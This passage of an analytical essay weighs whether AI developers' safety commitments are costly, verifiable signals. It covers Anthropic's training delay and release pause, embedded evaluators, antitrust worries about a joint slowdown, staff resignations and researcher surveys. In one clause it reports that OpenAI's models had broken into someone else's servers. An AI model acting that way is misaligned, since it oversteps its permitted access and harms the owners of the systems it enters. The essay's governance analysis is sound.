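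He proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each frontier company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. In November it added a training delay, a pause on general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

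| Act | Cost to the developer | Does it bind rivals more? | Can outsiders verify it? | Would it pay a leader anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | Some goodwill | No | Yes | Partly, through publicity |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff time, leaks, criticism | Only if a law copies Anthropic's practice | Partly | Yes, if customers value the scrutiny |
| Coordination among developers | Little, if all slow down equally | Yes, if it holds back followers | Only if members publish the terms | Yes |
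| Six-week training delay | Later sales from the next model | No | Only with access to company records | Partly, since a leader can afford it |
| Pause on general releases | Sales of new models | No | Mostly | Yes, while its current model leads |
| 14-day wait | Slower research | No | Only with access to company records | Probably not |

### The six-week delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the decision, and that a six-week delay was "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

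Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%. Based on second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, selling it six weeks later would cost about $1.1 billion. The true cost is probably lower, because Anthropic can use the idle chips to run experiments or serve customers in the meantime.

The benefit to the public looks much smaller. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or 5–7% of the delay's length, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and pretraining is only one source of progress.

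Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over a competitor, but it hardly changes when the industry reaches a dangerous capability. The delay is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than of a large gain in safety.

The pause is also hard to verify. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, an insider would expose it. Embedded evaluators could answer the question by comparing Anthropic's earlier training schedule with how it used its chips in November and December.

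How much a company gives up by pausing also depends on its competitors. OpenAI had also paused training that autumn, so Anthropic lost less of its lead than it would have if OpenAI had continued. OpenAI's own pause is weaker evidence of sincerity, because its models had just broken into someone else's servers, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to stop.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since the essay contained other news and the shares had recently fallen below their initial price, but the rise doesn't support the idea that restraint hurt the company.

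### The 14-day wait and the release pause

The 14-day wait sounds smaller than the training delay but could have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

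The wait becomes a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic as its models get better at research, so keeping to it would be a strong signal. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can drop it when the sacrifice grows. A law requiring the 60-day wait would be a firmer commitment, because Anthropic could not opt out. It would also remove the risk that a competitor gains by not waiting.

The pause on general releases is easier to check, because customers can see whether a new model is on sale. However, Anthropic announced it when Claude Fable 5.2 was already the leading public model on Raschka's index. Until a competitor passes Fable, Anthropic loses few customers by waiting, and trailing labs can't distil a model it doesn't sell. The pause would be much better evidence if Anthropic kept it up after OpenAI or Google took the lead.

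### Evaluators with desks but no powers

Embedded evaluators could check the promises that outsiders can't. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic staff earned, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers paid them as much as the staff, they would depend on those backers. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

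METR called part of Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate", which suggests it doesn't merely approve what it sees. But Karpf's point about power still holds, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. A contract that let evaluators report a broken promise without the company's permission would help, and a legal requirement would help more.

Karpf also objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, since they would make competitors adopt practices it already has. This is true of embedded evaluators, but a law requiring them would also prevent Anthropic from removing them.

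The laws Amodei asked for in November would restrict Anthropic in other ways too. He wants compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and he wants the government to be able to block even a company's internal use of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not shield companies from lawsuits. The draft bill that leaked six weeks earlier was weaker on testing, blocking and state law. Amodei may have changed his mind or responded to the backlash, and Anthropic's next legislative text should show which document better reflects what it wants.

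### Promises that did not last

Developers have a poor record of keeping promises that become expensive. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and former members said they had never received that much. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's graders also found that four companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

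A company can have good reasons to change a policy, since stopping alone may only hand the lead to a less careful company. But a promise that lapses when competitors misbehave lets the least careful competitor decide how careful everyone is. It also requires no sacrifice when it matters most. Observers should therefore give a new pledge little weight until the company has given something up to keep it.

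### Is a joint slowdown a cartel?

The commitments above mostly restrain Anthropic. The second step in Amodei's September plan, shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, would restrain its competitors too. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

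The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) put the objection bluntly: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Four consumers made a similar argument in *Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit filed on 18 September. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks. These statements may not amount to an illegal agreement, and the court will have to decide whether they do.

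The economic worry is reasonable. A company that slows down alone loses ground, but if all slow down together, each can keep its place and spend less, so even companies that cared nothing about safety might want a pact. If a pact let Anthropic cut its compute spending by a fifth from its second-quarter level, it would save $1.1 billion a quarter while customers waited longer for better models. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for alignment work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is right, support for coordination is weak evidence of a company's sincerity.

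Companies that cooperate on a public problem may be doing so to avoid competing to solve it. The US Justice Department accused American carmakers of this in 1969, when it sued them for conspiring since 1953 to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls under what they presented as a joint research programme. The carmakers settled without a trial.

Another old case helps explain why a sincere company might still ask for a waiver. An American society of engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that antitrust law does not accept the defence that competition is itself dangerous. Frontier developers could face the same problem. The *Buist* complaint does not claim that their safety concerns are fake, and it may not need to under that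 precedent.

Some lawyers think the companies need less antitrust relief than they suggest. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver implies. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Even Hanley and Rao, who call the request for an exemption a ruse, propose a way to structure safety talks.

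In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that a cartel will form, because technology executives compete too fiercely and Zuckerberg wants no part of one. A cartel also has to stop outsiders from undercutting it. The best open-weight model was only 93 days behind in early December, so leaders that slowed down by three months could lose most of their advantage to Moonshot. A pact among only the leaders would therefore be a poor way to make money unless something also held back the followers.

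That makes the companies' requests about outsiders especially revealing. Amodei calls for coordination and for continued limits on chip exports to China. He gives a security reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but the limits would also make a pact among the leading American companies more profitable.

A government could grant a waiver that gives the companies little opportunity for abuse. It could limit the waiver to named dangers, publish the terms, have officials attend the talks and set an end date. It could also forbid any discussion of prices, customers or ordinary products, and let smaller developers join on the same terms. If the leading companies accepted those conditions, the cartel objection would be much weaker.

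### People who gave up money

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that his fears were not a marketing stunt. He told Axios that he had left two months before he would have earned the right to keep any of his Anthropic shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he had accused both companies, so his warning could lower the value of those shares.

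Coxon's account is better evidence of what people inside the companies believe than of misconduct. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would come next, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at the company justify pressing on.

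Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Coxon's who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain from this admission, so it is more convincing than a general warning about powerful AI, which might also advertise the product.

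David Robinson left OpenAI weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He therefore knew the company's safety work far better than Coxon knew Anthropic's. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

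Robinson's evidence is a reason not to trust a developer just because it is rich, but the remedy he proposes could support concentration. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he wants the industry to copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power. Those safeguards are expensive, and few companies build airliners or run reactors, so someone who agrees with Robinson about OpenAI could still conclude that only a few organisations should build frontier models.

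Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk in 2024 when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the policy, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares. He kept his, but this hardly weakens the signal, because he expected to lose them when he refused to sign. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

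Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which estimated that Anthropic's delay gains two or three days. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so a low estimate helps its case that Anthropic should do more. Lifland's remark that the estimate is probably slightly too low is reassuring, but other forecasters should check the model.

Resigning from an AI company is not always a sacrifice. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team to which OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to judge this, but his criticism also helped Anthropic, the competitor he joined soon afterwards.

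People who resign in protest are also an unrepresentative sample, because colleagues who think the risks are under control have no reason to write an essay saying so. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a broader group, though most still have a stake in their companies. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

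### Taking the danger seriously without trusting the leaders

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, published an appeal on 8 October titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He agrees with Amodei that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but his appeal contradicts Anthropic's founding rationale, that careful people should build frontier models because others will build them anyway. The obvious objection is that the companies would become less careful if every careful employee left. The strength of that objection depends on how much influence these employees have. Hubinger's candour shows that they can speak openly, but Robinson's resignation suggests that doing so may not change much.

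Surveys reach researchers who have not chosen to campaign. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About as many respondents wanted AI to progress faster as wanted it to progress more slowly, so concern about the danger evidently did not bring agreement on what to do.

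*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports an earlier survey of whom 524 researchers trusted to develop AI in the public interest. The researchers placed high trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. The survey took place in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

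The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked more directly about control in a survey for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 82% said that if private companies developed artificial general intelligence, it should be publicly owned. Yet 70% opposed a halt to research that would last until people could fully control the technology. Most respondents therefore rejected both a halt and private ownership, a position far from entrusting the technology to five companies.

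In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Their answer is independent testimony against the belief that compute is the main ingredient. It looks weaker after the progress of 2026, although both better methods and larger training runs contributed to that progress.

All of these surveys include some people with a stake. Some respondents work for AI companies or hope to, and academics who lack compute might gain from public ownership. Researchers with strong views may also have been more likely to answer. Still, the results fit what the departing employees say. The belief that AI poses serious danger is common among people who don't profit from that belief, while support for leaving the technology to today's leaders is much less common.

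### Independent sceptics

Some researchers without a model to sell also dispute the companies' starting view of the danger. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, and think this will influence the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

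They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience here means the ability to withstand harm, for instance by fixing vulnerable software or preparing hospitals for an outbreak. If that works, it protects people however many developers there are, which weakens the case for having only a few. But slow institutions would offer much less protection if one escaped system could cause a catastrophe within days. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast the worst harms could happen, and nobody has yet observed such a harm.

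Kapoor and Narayanan had developed the point about numbers in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure, and that the technology would spread anyway. Their reputations are tied to this view, as Amodei's is to his, but neither Kapoor nor Narayanan would lose a market if theirs proved wrong.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that has long opposed the concentration of power in the technology industry, goes further in criticizing the companies. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that talk of artificial general intelligence distracts from the power companies already have and helps them gain more. The institute's criticism was predictable, so it is weaker evidence than a change of mind would be.

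AI Now, however, accepts a premise that helps the large developers. In its *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West argued that building large models takes enormous compute, which a few companies control. They saw this as a reason to reduce those companies' power, for example by separating the businesses that rent out compute from those that build models. Someone can therefore agree with Anthropic that only organisations with very large compute can reach the frontier, and still conclude that governments should change who owns the compute.
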